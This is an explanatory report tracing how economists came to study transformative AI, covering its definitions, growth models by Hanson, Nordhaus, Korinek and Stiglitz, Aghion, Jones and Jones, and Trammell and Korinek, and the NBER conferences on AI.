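# How mainstream economics came to study transformative AI

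## What do economists mean by transformative AI?

Transformative AI, or TAI, is artificial intelligence that causes a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution in much less time. For decades, most economists disregarded the prospect. In 2024 and 2025 they began holding conferences on it, and in July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a statement calling for preparation. It is hard to tell whether economists now expect such a change or have only become willing to study it, partly because they use the central terms in several ways.

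### A funder's term

The term "transformative AI" comes from outside economics. In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, planned to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wanted to classify AI by its importance for the world, without getting into disputes about questions such as machine consciousness. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that leads to a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution.

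Karnofsky admitted that this leaves a great deal to judgment, so the post adds a more detailed test that AI could pass in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. It could perform the tasks that accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or for more than half of world wages, at about the cost of hiring people. Or it could drive the transition directly, as a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon might. An economist would be likely to write only the second of these, about jobs and wages.

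Readers of Open Philanthropy's definition of transformative AI tended to miss how large a change it requires. Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. Many technologies reorganise a few industries, but that falls well short of what the definition requires.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto adopted the definition in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a research agenda they drafted for their colleagues in late 2024. They credit Karnofsky and add to his definition the condition that the transition must take much less time than the earlier revolutions did. One of their several benchmarks for recognising TAI is growth in real output of at least 30 percent a year, a figure that also comes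 from Open Philanthropy. They expect no single sharp boundary.

Tom Davidson, an analyst at the funder, defined "explosive growth" in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) as growth of more than 30 percent a year in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had defined TAI itself by growth of 20 to 30 percent a year. Both chose their figures because they are roughly ten times today's growth rate. Economic theory does not identify 30 percent as a threshold at which an economy starts to work differently.

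### The two regularities TAI would break

Growth theory starts from a handful of long-run patterns, now called the Kaldor facts, that the economist Nicholas Kaldor described in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Two of them are that output per person grows at a roughly constant rate and that the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital, stays roughly constant. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review they revised in 2025, Philip Trammell and Korinek (2023) conclude that machines able to replace workers throughout production would break both patterns.

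Since 1900, output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2 percent a year. World output has grown faster, by about 3 percent a year, because the population has grown and poorer countries have been catching up. Growth of 30 percent is therefore ten times the usual rate for world output and fifteen times the rate for output per person in the most advanced economies. Small differences in growth rates become large as they compound. In his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek estimates that living standards in rich countries are now about 20 times what they were before the Industrial Revolution. The last column below shows how long a 20-fold rise takes at each rate.

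| Growth per year | Time to double | Time to grow twentyfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 years | 151 years |
| 3 percent | 23 years | 101 years |
| 6 percent | 12 years | 51 years |
| 10 percent | 7 years | 31 years |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | 11 years |

If output grew by 30 percent a year and the population held steady, average income would grow as much in less than twelve years as it has over the past two and a half centuries.

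Steady growth is fairly new. In the historical series that Davidson uses, world growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The early figures are much less reliable than the recent ones. Growth looks constant over the last 150 years, but over the last 10,000 it looks like an acceleration that paused. Much of the disagreement over explosive growth is about which of these records deserves more weight.

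The labour share has held less steady. Economists usually put it at about two thirds, and Trammell and Korinek do the same by setting the present capital share at 33 percent. Recent American data no longer fit that figure. In the nonfarm business sector, labour's share fell from 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 to 53.7 percent at the start of 2026, according to Matt Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. It fell to 52.8 percent the next quarter, the lowest on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. In a speech covered in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, said the share had stayed between 60 and 65 percent from the Second World War until 2001, when it began to decline.

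Today's AI cannot have started a decline that began in 2001, so a falling labour share is not by itself a sign that TAI has arrived. The American share has also fallen by only about 13 points in 65 years, whereas in the models of TAI it falls towards zero.

### Productivity, substitution and bottlenecks

Growth and the labour share are outcomes. Economists explain them using three further terms, two of which appear in newer definitions of TAI.

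Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of all inputs combined. Labour productivity, the more familiar measure, is output per hour of work, whereas TFP also includes capital among the inputs, as the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) explains. A bakery raises its TFP if it makes more loaves with the same ovens and hours of work, but not if it makes more only because it bought a second oven.

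The finished version of the research agenda, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), defines TAI as AI that raises TFP growth to at least 3 to 5 times its historical average, according to the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025). If growth in output per person rose in proportion, it would go from 2 percent a year to between 6 and 10 percent, and output per person would double every 7 to 12 years. That would be extraordinarily fast for any rich country, but far below the 30 percent a year associated with explosive growth. An economist can therefore consistently expect TAI in the 2025 sense and dismiss explosive growth.

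The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. For taxis and drivers it is close to zero, since a second taxi is no use to someone already driving one. For two brands of petrol it is very high. What matters most is whether the number lies above or below 1, and a small calculation shows why. Let machines K and labour L produce output Y according to a standard formula,

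Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (ε − 1)/ε,

where ε is the elasticity. Start with one unit of each, so that output is 1 and labour receives half of it. Now multiply the machines by a hundred and leave the workforce alone. If ε is 0.5, output does not quite double, because there are too few workers to use the machines, and those scarce workers collect 99 percent of it. If ε is 2, output rises about thirtyfold and the labour share drops to 9 percent.

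Workers in that second economy are still better off. They receive 9 percent of an output thirty times as large, where before they received half, so their total pay is 5.5 times what it was. Wages can therefore rise even as labour's share of income collapses. Trammell and Korinek find that wages could also fall, depending on natural resources and on which kinds of technology firms choose to develop.

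The same review defines TAI as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. On the evidence it cites, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is no higher than 1 today, so growth needs both more machines and technology that makes workers more productive.

A bottleneck, or weak link, is a task that stays slow or scarce and so limits total output no matter how productive the other tasks become. Korinek's lecture gives the example of a product that takes 100 steps, of which machines can do only 99. The remaining step limits how much can be produced. Korinek adds that real bottlenecks are somewhat less rigid, since a firm short of energy, for example, will look for methods that use less of it.

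### Capabilities and effects

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. AGI is defined by its capability and TAI by its effect, so either could in principle arrive without the other. Karnofsky imagined a case of TAI without AGI, in which AI reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up technological progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but lacks many other human abilities.

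Whether AGI would necessarily be transformative is more contentious. Karnofsky thought that anything that deserved to be called AGI would probably be transformative too. Korinek calls the two ideas "close substitutes" but is more cautious. Korinek estimates that only 10 to 20 percent of the economy is purely cognitive work, and that most other jobs have an important physical part. Human-level or even superhuman intelligence would make this cognitive work far more efficient without necessarily raising growth dramatically, though it would give investors a strong reason to automate the rest. Much also depends on how AGI is defined. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", which, taken literally, includes a lot of physical work.

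Full automation, in which machines can perform every task that human workers now perform, including physical ones, goes further than either definition of AGI. The word "now" is needed because people move on to new tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that machines have probably taken over more than 80 percent of what workers did in 1800, so a figure for the share of tasks automated means little without a base year. The word "can" is needed because people might still do some tasks that machines could do. Parents might keep hiring a human nanny even when a capable robot costs less, and Korinek has conjectured that demand for people could last in childcare, sport, the arts and religious services.

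Even the economists who draw these distinctions do not always keep to them. In September 2025 Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, who wrote the research agenda, held a conference on TAI under the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the US network whose conferences and working papers set much of the profession's agenda. They asked the speakers to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* explains the phrase as millions of systems at or above the level of the best human minds, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. This describes what the systems can do, not their effect on the economy. The choice of definition matters because if TAI is defined by its capabilities, the main question is whether it will transform the economy, which would be true by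 definition if TAI meant whatever transforms the economy.

### Studying, believing and advising

In this report, mainstream economics means the leading university departments, the main journals, the central banks and the NBER. The NBER runs programmes on subjects from asset pricing to health economics, and a conference there is good evidence that a subject has become respectable, but poor evidence of what the participants expect to happen.

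Brynjolfsson, an organiser of the 2025 conference, asked participants to "suspend disbelief", assume the technology exists and work out what would follow in their own fields. Agrawal and colleagues defend the exercise as the analysis of a "non-zero probability scenario", which is a very weak claim about likelihood. Trammell and Korinek likewise decline to say how probable their scenarios are. In the NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek argues that economists should analyse such scenarios anyway because the consequences would be so large, even though the forecasts are profoundly uncertain.

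The same documents also express beliefs about what will happen. The introduction to the conference volume opens with its editors' view that the world is on the threshold of perhaps the greatest economic transformation since the Industrial Revolution, though other contributors may not share it. Trammell and Korinek argue that if machines able to do all work can be built at any price, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying, so rapid growth and a plummeting labour share will probably come at some point. They don't say when.

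Giving policy advice about TAI is also separate from expecting it. NBER guidelines bar policy recommendations, so the conference volume sets out frameworks for policy without recommending any, whatever its contributors may want governments to do. Elsewhere, people give advice about TAI without thinking it likely. Karnofsky put the chance of TAI within twenty years at 10 percent or more, and considered that high enough to make its risks a priority for a large funder. An economist could also expect TAI soon and want governments to leave it alone. The signatures of July 2026 are therefore evidence of what the signers want done, but to find out what they expect, someone would have to ask them for probabilities.

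## How did economists treat the idea before 2020?

Before 2020, most economists set aside the possibility that machines might replace most human labour, but they had reasons, and some of the exceptions are famous. In 1821, David Ricardo discussed machines that replace workers, and John Maynard Keynes and Wassily Leontief later forecast that machines would eventually do most human work. The economist Robin Hanson named these predecessors in his 2001 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* and wrote that there seemed to be very little research on the consequences.

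### Why most economists dismissed it

The main reason was the historical record. In 1900, 41 percent of American workers were in agriculture, and by 2000 only 2 percent were. Machines took over most of the farm work without causing mass unemployment, because people moved into factories and later into services, while wages rose and hours fell. Walter Frick recounts this history in Harvard Business Review's *AI Is Making Economists Rethink the Story of Automation* and reports that economists came to see the effects of technology as "somewhere between benign and benevolent". Much of the new work was in jobs that nobody had foreseen. David Autor of MIT found that more than 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940.

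Economists also had a theoretical argument that automation creates work as well as removing it. If a machine makes something more cheaply, customers, owners or the remaining workers end up with more money, and their spending creates work elsewhere. People who fear automation often assume instead that there is a fixed amount of work to do, so that every job a machine takes is gone for good, which economists call the lump-of-labour fallacy. Autor and Anna Salomons of Utrecht University checked the argument against data from 19 countries over more than 35 years, in a study summarised in NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Employment fell in the industries where productivity rose, but national employment generally grew as national productivity did.

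However, the argument shows only that there will be demand for more work, not that people will do it. Displaced farm workers found jobs because factories and offices needed things that only people could do. If machines could also do the work created by the extra spending, there could be plenty of work but very little for people. According to Frick, the older models also assumed that technology left no one worse off, so economists could hardly have used them to find out whether it might.

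The third reason was that growth per person had stayed near 2 percent a year through the spread of electricity, cars and computers. Anyone who had predicted that one of these would permanently raise the growth rate would have been wrong. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones took this record seriously, and one of the main questions in their 2017 paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, was whether AI is compatible with constant growth.

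### Hanson's machine workers

Hanson wanted a model that could account for two centuries of rising wages and still allow machines to replace people. The paper starts from a standard growth model, in which output Y depends on general technology A, labour L, ordinary computers M and all other capital K, and makes one change to labour:

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ, with L = H + U.

H is human labour, and U is the labour of machines intelligent enough to do a person's job. These machines compete with workers, whereas ordinary computers make workers more productive.

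While computers are expensive, nobody buys machine workers, so U is zero and wages rise with output per person, as they have in reality. Eventually computers become cheap enough for a machine worker to earn back its cost. Investors then keep adding machine workers until another one is no more profitable than another ordinary computer. From then on, a person can earn only what a machine earns for the same work, and wages fall along with the price of computers.

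Growth speeds up at the same point. In Hanson's model the steady growth rate is

g = (a + αn + γp) / (1 − β − γ),

where a is the growth of general technology, n is population growth and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson chose what the paper calls conservative values: α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, technology growing by 1 percent a year, population by 1.5 percent, and computer prices halving every two years, which makes p about 35 percent. Without machine workers the economy grows by 4.3 percent a year and doubles in 16 years. With them, labour's exponent of 0.25 passes from people to computers, so α drops to zero and γ rises to 0.27. The top of the fraction goes from 2.1 to 10.4 percent, the bottom shrinks from 0.48 to 0.23, and growth jumps to 45 percent a year. Output then doubles every 18 months.

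This result follows because computers improve much faster than technology in general, and because firms can add machine workers as fast as they need them, whereas the human population grows slowly. The number of machine workers grows even faster than output, so output per worker falls, much as Thomas Malthus expected in any population that grew without restraint. Wages could fall below what a person needs to live, and people could still become rich, but only by owning capital.

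Some of Hanson's variations matter for later debates. In one, customers insist on human service often enough to keep the exponent on human labor at 0.05. Output then doubles every 27 months, growing about 31 percent a year, and wages rise with it. Growth can therefore pass the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth while people still have jobs. In another, computers take over jobs one at a time, starting with those in which people have the smallest advantage. Under Hanson's assumptions, computers' share of all kinds of job could still rise from a quarter to three quarters in only four years.

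In a third version, technology improves with experience. Moving less than 4 percent of labour's exponent from people to computers then cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and moving slightly more makes growth accelerate without limit. This version is harder to believe, because so much automation has already happened without causing such growth. Hanson kept to the simpler versions so that nobody could blame the dramatic results on an odd assumption.

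The paper's biggest omission, which Hanson acknowledged, is that it does not consider the new kinds of jobs that most economists were counting on. Hanson also cited his earlier projection from historical trends, which gave a median date of around 2025 for world output to start doubling every one to two years. Nothing close to that had happened by then, although Hanson had warned that the uncertainty was large.

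Hanson relied more on history in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a later essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He uses "singularity" to mean a sudden and lasting jump in the growth rate, and counts at least two. The number of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming population doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy has doubled about every 15 years. The growth rate therefore rose about 250-fold with the change to farming and about 60-fold with the change to industry. Hanson concluded that another such change would bring doubling times of between a week and a month. That seems too fast even on the essay's own figures, since dividing 15 years by 250 gives about three weeks and by 60 gives three months.

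Two past transitions are very little to extrapolate from, and Hanson admitted that the evidence becomes more speculative further back in time. The essay's economic argument does not depend on them. It compares human jobs to a landscape that a rising sea of machine ability is slowly flooding. So far machines have taken over only a few low-lying tasks and made much of the remaining human work more valuable. But if many jobs lie at about the same height, a small further rise would flood them all at once. Hanson expected this if the first capable machines were computer copies of human brains, because such copies would be about as good as people at nearly everything.

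### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus of Yale, who won the 2018 Nobel prize for work on climate change, asked whether there was any sign of such a jump in the economic data. His paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021), circulated from 2015 and appeared in a leading journal six years later.

Nordhaus built a model in which the number of workers stays constant, technology makes capital 10 percent more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital (computers, software and the like) is 1.25. Because the elasticity is above 1, capital gradually takes over. Growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation never changes. An economy on that path should show certain symptoms well in advance, and Nordhaus looked for six of them. The table follows a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *[Link post] Are we approaching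 the singularity?*

| Expected as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing | Fail |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100 percent | It was rising by about 0.5 percent a year | Pass, but about a century away |
| Capital becomes very cheap | Apart from computers, its price was falling slowly | Fail |
| The capital stock grows relative to output | It was slowly shrinking relative to output | Fail |
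| Information capital becomes a larger part of the capital stock | It was, slowly | Pass, but more than a century away |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing | Fail |

The economy failed four of the six tests. At the rates implied by the other two, growth would take a century or more to pass 20 percent a year. Nordhaus concluded that "the growth Singularity is not near". According to the forum summary, this means not before 2100.

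In a blog post, *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson praised Nordhaus's paper as a standard for future work and asked whether anyone could find a simple model of a singularity that fitted the data better. He also pointed out that the best estimates put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital below 1, in which case the process in Nordhaus's model would never start.

In Hanson's model, growth stays at its ordinary rate until machine workers become worth buying, so an economist applying Nordhaus's tests shortly before then might find nothing unusual. Nordhaus also expected wages to rise faster and faster, whereas Hanson expected them to fall once machines could do most jobs. Slow wage growth therefore counts against Nordhaus's version of a singularity but not clearly against Hanson's. But the absence of early signs doesn't support Hanson's model just because the model predicts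 it.

The tests are most persuasive against the idea that computers had already begun a gradual takeoff by 2015. They are much weaker evidence about machines that did not yet exist. Still, Nordhaus, a leading economist, took the question seriously enough to write a paper on it, even though his answer was no. That makes it hard to argue that economists had ignored the question.

### Korinek and Stiglitz on who would gain

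Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz of Columbia, another Nobel laureate, were more interested in who would benefit from growth than in how fast the economy might grow. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) write that "we economists set ourselves too easy a goal" if economists say only that progress can make everyone better off and not how to bring that about.

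Their central model uses much the same device as Hanson's. Output is Y = F(K, H + M), where M is now machine labour that can perfectly replace human labour H. Adding one more machine worker raises output by what that worker produces. It also makes labour more plentiful relative to capital, so wages fall and the return on capital rises. Workers lose exactly as much from these price changes as capital owners gain.

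In the long run, the outcome depends on which other inputs are scarce. If people can produce more of every input, including machine workers, investment alone can keep the economy growing, even without further inventions. Capital and machine labour may then expand together while the human wage stays the same. Labour's share of income falls to zero, but workers are no poorer. If production also needs land or some other input that nobody can make more of, machines and people compete for it, its price rises, real wages fall, and the owners of that input collect the gains.

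Korinek and Stiglitz drew a fairly hopeful conclusion from the second case. Taxing land does not reduce the amount of it, so a government could tax the landowners' windfall and compensate workers without discouraging production. They also argued that this compensation is consistent with market principles because it replaces missing insurance. If people could have bought insurance before knowing whether they would be workers or innovators, they would have insured against this risk. They did not address the harder question of whether a government would adopt such a policy.

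They agreed that the lump of labour is a fallacy but found two other ways in which technology could cause unemployment. Wages might not fall far enough to keep everyone employed, for example because workers who feel underpaid put in less effort, which leads employers to pay fewer people more. Or machines might eliminate jobs faster than people can find new ones. They argued that this happened in the Great Depression, which they attributed to rapid progress in agriculture. Farming needed fewer workers, farm incomes collapsed, and people on the land could not afford to retrain and move. The example shows why they were not reassured about the next few decades by the fact that workers had eventually adjusted to new technology over the previous two centuries. Many economists would give other causes for the Depression.

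In the final part of the paper, Korinek and Stiglitz turned to superhuman AI and asked readers for "a certain suspension of disbelief", nearly the same request that Brynjolfsson would make of the NBER's speakers eight years later. They imagined AI systems that act for themselves, have no owners, earn more than people do, and cost less and less to make. At first people gain from trading with them. Later the machines bid up the price of land and energy until many people decide they cannot afford children, and the human population shrinks. Korinek and Stiglitz suggested forbidding people to sell their share of such resources, which would create a kind of human "reservation".

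Korinek and Stiglitz cited surveys in which the median AI expert expected human-level AI around 2040 to 2050, but they gave no odds of their own. In their 2018 slides for a policy conference in Washington, *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution*, they called people who regard AI as just another wave of automation "techno-pessimists". These people are pessimistic about the technology, so they worry the least about jobs.

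### The Toronto conferences

Korinek and Stiglitz wrote their paper for the NBER's first conference on the economics of AI, held in Toronto in September 2017. Agrawal organised it with his Toronto colleagues Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. Cowen (2017), the economist who served as discussant for Korinek and Stiglitz, wrote in his blog post *nber conference artificial intelligence* that "many luminaries were present".

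The organisers had a much more modest idea of AI. In *Economic Policy for Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) treat progress in AI as a fall in the price of prediction, which means using known information to fill in missing information, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Their paper for Toronto separates prediction from judgment, which is deciding how much each possible outcome matters. Cheaper prediction generally makes judgment more valuable, so AI raises the value of people's work if they supply the judgment. This was a sensible description of the AI that companies were using in 2017, and it let economists apply ordinary tools to an unfamiliar technology. But it assumes that people will keep supplying the judgment, and economists who doubt that need a different model.

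The NBER programme had fourteen papers, on subjects including privacy, trade, competition and market design. Judging by the titles and abstracts, only two considered an economy that AI had radically transformed. One was by Korinek and Stiglitz. The other was the growth paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones, which discussed singularities alongside more ordinary automation. Autor and Salomons addressed the fear of mass unemployment, but as a hypothesis to test on past data.

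People at the conference talked about the larger possibility more than the programme suggested. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist with a Nobel prize in economics, was there to comment on a paper about behavioural economics. He used some of the time to reflect on the previous day, when people had kept asking, in talks and in conversation, whether AI could eventually do whatever people can do. Kahneman saw no reason to set limits, according to a transcript in Equitable Growth's *Must-Watch*. He said the brain is a computer made of meat and "there is no magic there". The published version adds that there is not very much people can do that "computers will not eventually be programmed to do". Agrawal and colleagues recall that Agrawal opened the 2025 conference on transformative AI by reading passages from the published version aloud.

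Kahneman said "eventually" but gave no date, so someone could agree with him entirely and still expect ordinary growth for the rest of the century. His remark also didn't mention wages or output. Still, it shows that in 2017 a celebrated speaker could tell a room of leading economists that machines would match people at nearly everything.

The conference became an annual event, and a few related papers appeared each year. According to NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Korinek spoke on artificially intelligent agents in the economy, the Nobel laureate Edmund Phelps on robots in growth models, and the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. The 21-paper programme in NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) includes "Robots Are Us: Some Economics of Human Replacement", by Jeffrey Sachs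 and three co-authors. Most of the other papers were about how AI and data were being used at the time, such as in lending or Boston's restaurant inspections.

AI laboratories were barely represented. The NBER list of participants for 2019 has about 120 names, and only one, Jack Clark of OpenAI, appears under a laboratory whose stated aim was AGI. Hal Varian came from Google, and Matt Taddy and Gregory Lewis came from Amazon. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, appears under the University of Toronto. The list is an imperfect guide because the NBER later updated some affiliations. One entry in the 2019 programme places Clark at Anthropic, which did not exist until two years later.

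Clark was only one name in 120, but he gave a dinner talk and presented a paper with Hadfield on regulating AI for safety. Still, economists mostly heard from AI's builders and investors over meals. The 2017 dinner panel consisted of Hinton and two other leading AI researchers, who between them held posts at Google, Facebook and Apple. Doina Precup of the AI laboratory DeepMind gave the dinner keynote in 2018, and the investor Steve Jurvetson gave a lunch talk subtitled "Iterating to Superintelligence" in 2019. Well before 2020, economists had met people who took superintelligence seriously, but they seldom wrote papers about it themselves.

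### Few followers, little data, no venue

In 2001, Hanson had called research on the consequences of machine intelligence scarce. In their *Introduction* to the conference volume, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb still found "little economics research on the topic" of any kind of AI, and most of what they found came from studies of earlier technologies such as factory robots. Hanson, Nordhaus, and Korinek and Stiglitz had each built a model that other economists could have extended or challenged, but no research programme developed around these models.

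A shortage of data helps to explain why few economists studied transformative AI before 2020. A factory robot does a few tasks in one place, so economists could learn little from its effect on wages about a machine that could move from one occupation to another. No such machine was for sale, so nobody could measure how easily one would replace a worker. Hanson had to choose plausible numbers, Nordhaus used statistics from an economy without these machines, and Korinek and Stiglitz relied mainly on theory. Young economists who needed publications had good reason to study something they could measure.

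There was also no regular place to present such work. Hanson wrote the 2001 paper at a school of public health and had announced the first version in Hanson (1998), *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, a message to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technology. Nordhaus's paper took more than five years to go from draft to journal publication. Some of its keenest readers during that time were longtermists, people who give great moral weight to the distant future. One of them wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the paper had been "widely discussed among longtermists" since 2018. Someone asked where, and was told that the discussion was mostly in informal personal conversations.

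## When would automation produce explosive growth?

Several later models of explosive growth build on the growth paper from the Toronto conference. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treat AI as the latest stage of a process of automation that began at least 200 years ago. They found that machines could take over almost every task while the economy kept growing at 2 percent a year. But if machines take over every task, or enough research work, growth can accelerate without limit.

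### Why automating almost everything may not be enough

The three economists start from a simple model by Joseph Zeira, in which output is

Y = A K^α L^(1−α).

If technology improves at rate g and machines do a share α of tasks, output per worker grows in the long run at g / (1 − α). This is faster than g because better technology raises output, part of the extra output pays for new machines, and those machines raise output again. If g is 1.33 percent a year, output per worker grows 2 percent a year when machines do a third of the tasks, 4 percent when they do two thirds, and 13 percent when they do nine tenths.

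Machines have been taking over tasks since the spinning jenny, so Zeira's formula implies that growth and capital's share of income should both have risen steadily. For most of the twentieth century, neither did. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have suggested that new tasks for people may appear as fast as machines take over old ones. Zeira's formula also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1. Aghion, Jones and Jones explore the case where it is below 1, which makes every task a potential bottleneck.

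Their version makes output from a large number of tasks:

Y = (average of X_i^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (ε − 1)/ε,

where X_i is how much of task i gets done and ε is the elasticity. Machines or people can do the automated tasks, but only people can do the rest. With just two equally weighted tasks and an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is the harmonic mean of the two:

Y = 2 / (1/X₁ + 1/X₂).

With one unit of each of two tasks, output is 1. If machines then do a hundred times as much of the first task, output rises to 1.98. If they make the first task infinitely productive, output rises only to 2. If everyone who used to do the first task then moves to the second, there are two units of the second task and output reaches 4, but no further improvement in the machines will raise it.

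The same arithmetic works for any number of tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, if machines do a share b of the tasks in unlimited quantities and everyone works on the rest, output rises to 1/(1 − b)² times its original level. Output is 4 times as high when machines do half the tasks, 100 times as high at 90 percent, and 10,000 times as high at 99 percent. Output can therefore rise enormously despite bottlenecks. But automating a given share of tasks raises output only once, and growth continues only while machines keep taking over more tasks.

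If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, the ceiling on output rises by about 2 percent a year indefinitely, even as the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero. When Aghion, Jones and Jones simulated this, growth was steady and capital's share of income levelled off at around a third, so workers still earned two thirds of all income while doing almost none of the tasks. This happens because machine-made goods become so cheap that people spend a shrinking share of their income on them, but keep spending on the scarce human tasks. Growth then depends on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve". William Baumol described the same pattern in the 1960s, observing that industries with fast productivity growth tend to become a smaller part of the economy.

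The result is a possibility rather than a forecast. It requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress, which the paper calls too extreme because people also invent better machines for tasks already automated. When the simulations included both kinds of progress, growth or the capital share generally drifted upwards. The simulations came closer to American history only when thirty-year bursts of automation alternated with thirty-year pauses. The outcome also depends heavily on whether machines will take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, which no one knows.

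### When machines can build machines

Once machines can do every task, output no longer depends on the number of workers, and the production formula shrinks to Y = AK. A is now output per unit of capital. If people save a fraction s of output and a fraction δ of the machines wears out each year, the economy grows at

growth = sA − δ.

Full automation can bring merely brisk growth or something close to an explosion, depending on how quickly a machine can produce output worth its own cost. With a saving rate of 0.3 and depreciation of 0.05, if each unit of capital produces 0.33 units of output a year, a machine takes three years to do this and growth is 0.3 × 0.33 − 0.05, or about 5 percent. If each unit of capital produces 1 unit of output, a machine takes one year and growth is 25 percent. To reach 30 percent growth at the same saving rate, a machine would have to produce its own cost in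 a little over ten months.

Trammell and Korinek describe A as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year, so it depends on robots and factories that do not yet exist. Today's capital stock is a poor guide to A because it includes houses and roads, and because people still do much of the work that it makes possible.

If A also improves at rate g, the economy grows at rate g + sA − δ, which increases as A rises. With A starting at 0.33 and improving by 2 percent a year, growth rises gradually from about 7 percent to 27 percent after 55 years, with no abrupt change in any single year. Aghion, Jones and Jones call this a Type I explosion, in which the growth rate rises without bound but output is finite at every date.

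This kind of growth can also begin before machines can do every task. In the bottleneck example, automating a larger fraction of the remaining tasks each year raises growth, but only as long as there are enough machines to do all the newly automated work. With a saving rate of 0.3, depreciation of 0.05 and A equal to 1, there are too few machines once automation exceeds 12.5 percent of the remaining tasks a year. Above that rate, people do some tasks that machines could do, an extra machine substitutes perfectly for an extra worker, and growth levels off at 25 percent, the same as under full automation. Trammell and Korinek credit Korinek and Donghyun Suh with the general result. But automation would have to continue at that speed, because if it stopped, the remaining human tasks would become a bottleneck again.

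Natural resources are another possible limit. Trammell and Korinek put the resource share of income at under 5 percent, and consider a case where that share stays fixed while machines take over everything that people do. Capital's share then rises from 33 to 95 percent. By the same multiplier as in Zeira's model, technical progress of 1 percent a year then produces growth of 20 percent a year instead of 1.5 percent. So this resource constraint prevents growth from accelerating forever but still allows it to rise more than tenfold.

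They doubt that a stricter limit will bind in the foreseeable future, partly because people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. But if energy use grew by 30 percent a year along with output, it would equal that rate in about 32 years. Explosive growth could continue for decades only if people produced much more from each unit of energy or found energy elsewhere.

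### Why ideas get harder to find

In these models technology improves at a fixed pace, whoever does the research. If AI can do research, the pace may change too. Trammell and Korinek use a standard formula for it:

growth of technology ∝ L^λ / A^β.

L is now the number of researchers. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. The exponent β is above zero if ideas get harder to find as technology advances, because people have already found the easier ones. The ratio λ/β matters most because it determines how much more research effort it takes to keep technology improving at the same rate once it has doubled.

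| Where the estimate comes from | λ/β | Research effort needed after technology doubles |
|---|---|---|
| The whole economy | about 1/3 | 8 times as much |
| The whole economy, allowing for a fall in researchers' average ability | about 3/5 | 3.2 times as much |
| AI software | above 1 | less than twice as much |
| Semiconductors | about 5 | 1.15 times as much |

The first estimate comes from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. It explains why technology has improved at a roughly constant rate for more than a century while the number of researchers has grown greatly, a fact that had puzzled growth economists. On this view, steady growth requires an ever larger research workforce and so, eventually, a growing population.

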